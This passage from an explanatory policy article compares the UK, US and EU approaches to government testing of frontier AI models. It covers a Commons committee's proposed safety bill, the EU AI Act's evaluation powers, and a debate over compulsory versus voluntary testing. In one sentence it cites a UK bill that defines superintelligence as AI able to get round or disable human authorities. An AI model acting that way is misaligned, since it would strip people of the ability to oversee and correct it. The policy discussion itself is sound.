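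Britain still has no law that requires developers to submit models for testing. Labour promised one in February 2024, while in opposition, when Kyle said it would replace the voluntary code with a statutory one, according to Silicon UK's *Labour Would Bring In Mandatory AI Safety Testing*. As technology secretary that November, he said he would legislate within a year. By March 2025, Chi Onwurah, who chaired the Commons technology committee, was asking whether ministers had held the bill back because of American criticism of European regulation, according to Jackson's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* (2025). There was still no government bill in September 2026, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

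Another Commons committee, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, has since called for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. It wants a new regulator, separate from UK AISI, that could require independent checks of a company's safety claims, pause risky training and block a release. UK AISI would supply technical evidence, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*.

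Ministers have announced a much smaller change. They plan to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to cover the reporting and review of serious AI incidents and near misses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. A separate bill from the Labour MP Alex Sobel would ban artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI that could get round or disable human authorities and so seriously damage British security. It would also let the government monitor and restrict the inputs used to build such systems. The bill was due for debate on 13 November but had no government backing.

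| Measure | Status | Access to models | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill proposed by the Commons committee | No government bill | Independent evaluators would get meaningful access | Incident reports would be compulsory, and the committee says the public should know the evidence behind safety limits |
| Amendments to the UK cyber bill | Announced in October 2026 | No new right to test announced | Companies might have to report incidents, but not necessarily to the public |
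| US testing framework | Final since August 2026 | Voluntary, for up to 30 days, for models with advanced cyber abilities | Nondisclosure rules apply |
| EU AI Act | Commission's powers in force since 2 August 2026 | Compulsory when the Commission orders an evaluation | No general duty to publish results |

Under the American framework, officials could examine models more closely while the public learns less about them. The June order subjects testing to confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements, and the government uses a classified benchmark to set the threshold for review. As a civilian agency, CAISI had been able to share results with the public and other researchers, but a national-security memo that month left it out of the section on AI threats.

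Article 92 of the EU's AI Act already gives the European Commission a legal right to evaluate general-purpose models, meaning ones that can do many kinds of task. The Commission can do this if it can't tell from a company's documents whether the company has followed the law, or to investigate serious risks to the EU as a whole. It can demand access to a model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to test it. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

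Under Article 93, the Commission can also require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. But the Act doesn't require developers to get the Commission's approval before releasing a model, and it protects trade secrets. It gives the Commission much stronger access than UK AISI has, without guaranteeing that the public will see the results.

### Should testing be compulsory?

The committee argues for compulsory testing because companies currently judge their own models. Developers told MPs that they would not release unsafe models, but each applies its own threshold and decides whether its model meets it. Some models also can't be recalled once people have copied them, so testing after release may come too late. Toh similarly argued that letting companies police themselves weakens independent checks. Developers can currently decline a test to avoid an awkward result.

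Defenders of voluntary testing reply that institutes get better information when companies cooperate than when they are compelled. De Zoete credited "trusted relationships" for his institute's access to the models that represent the biggest jumps in ability. Narayan has said he cares more about safety than about any particular mechanism, and has kept legislation as an option. In the US, Victoria Espinel, head of the trade group Business Software Alliance, welcomed the June order's "voluntary and phased approach", according to TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* (2026).

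The best evidence for their view is UK AISI's biology work with OpenAI, in which the company shared safeguards it was still building. A law requiring a company to deliver a model by a certain date can't easily make its engineers explain unfinished work. The committee's plan to keep UK AISI separate from the regulator might preserve some of this openness, but engineers may still become more guarded if the institute's evidence can lead to a ban.

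A British law requiring access for testing might not have secured Mythos 5.1. Anthropic was offering the model only to American organisations, so a regulator had no British release to delay, and the US government could use export controls to forbid the company from sharing it. The EU would have a similar problem with a model not sold in Europe. Statutory access would be most useful when a company wants to sell a model in a country but doesn't want that country's government to test it first.

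Other critics don't want governments to lead this testing. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, an education company, argued that the market should develop standard tests. It warned that compulsory government tests would slow American developers, and that large companies might use them to hold back open-source competitors. The second concern is serious because large companies can afford compliance much more easily than small ones. The concern about delay applies less to the 30-day review, which Sacks himself called "a game changer" because developers could comply without postponing their releases.

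Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, thought the June order was a step in the right direction but objected to letting the NSA director decide which models qualify. He said officials could "weaponize" the process against companies they were in conflict with, such as Anthropic. The Defense Department had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which bars defence contractors from using its technology, and Anthropic was suing to overturn the label, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

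Anthropic wants more government involvement, but through "strong regulation" that applies equally to every frontier developer and follows a transparent process. Published criteria would make it easier to spot unfair treatment. Under the current US framework, both the threshold for review and the test results can stay secret, so outsiders can't check whether officials are stricter with one company than with another.
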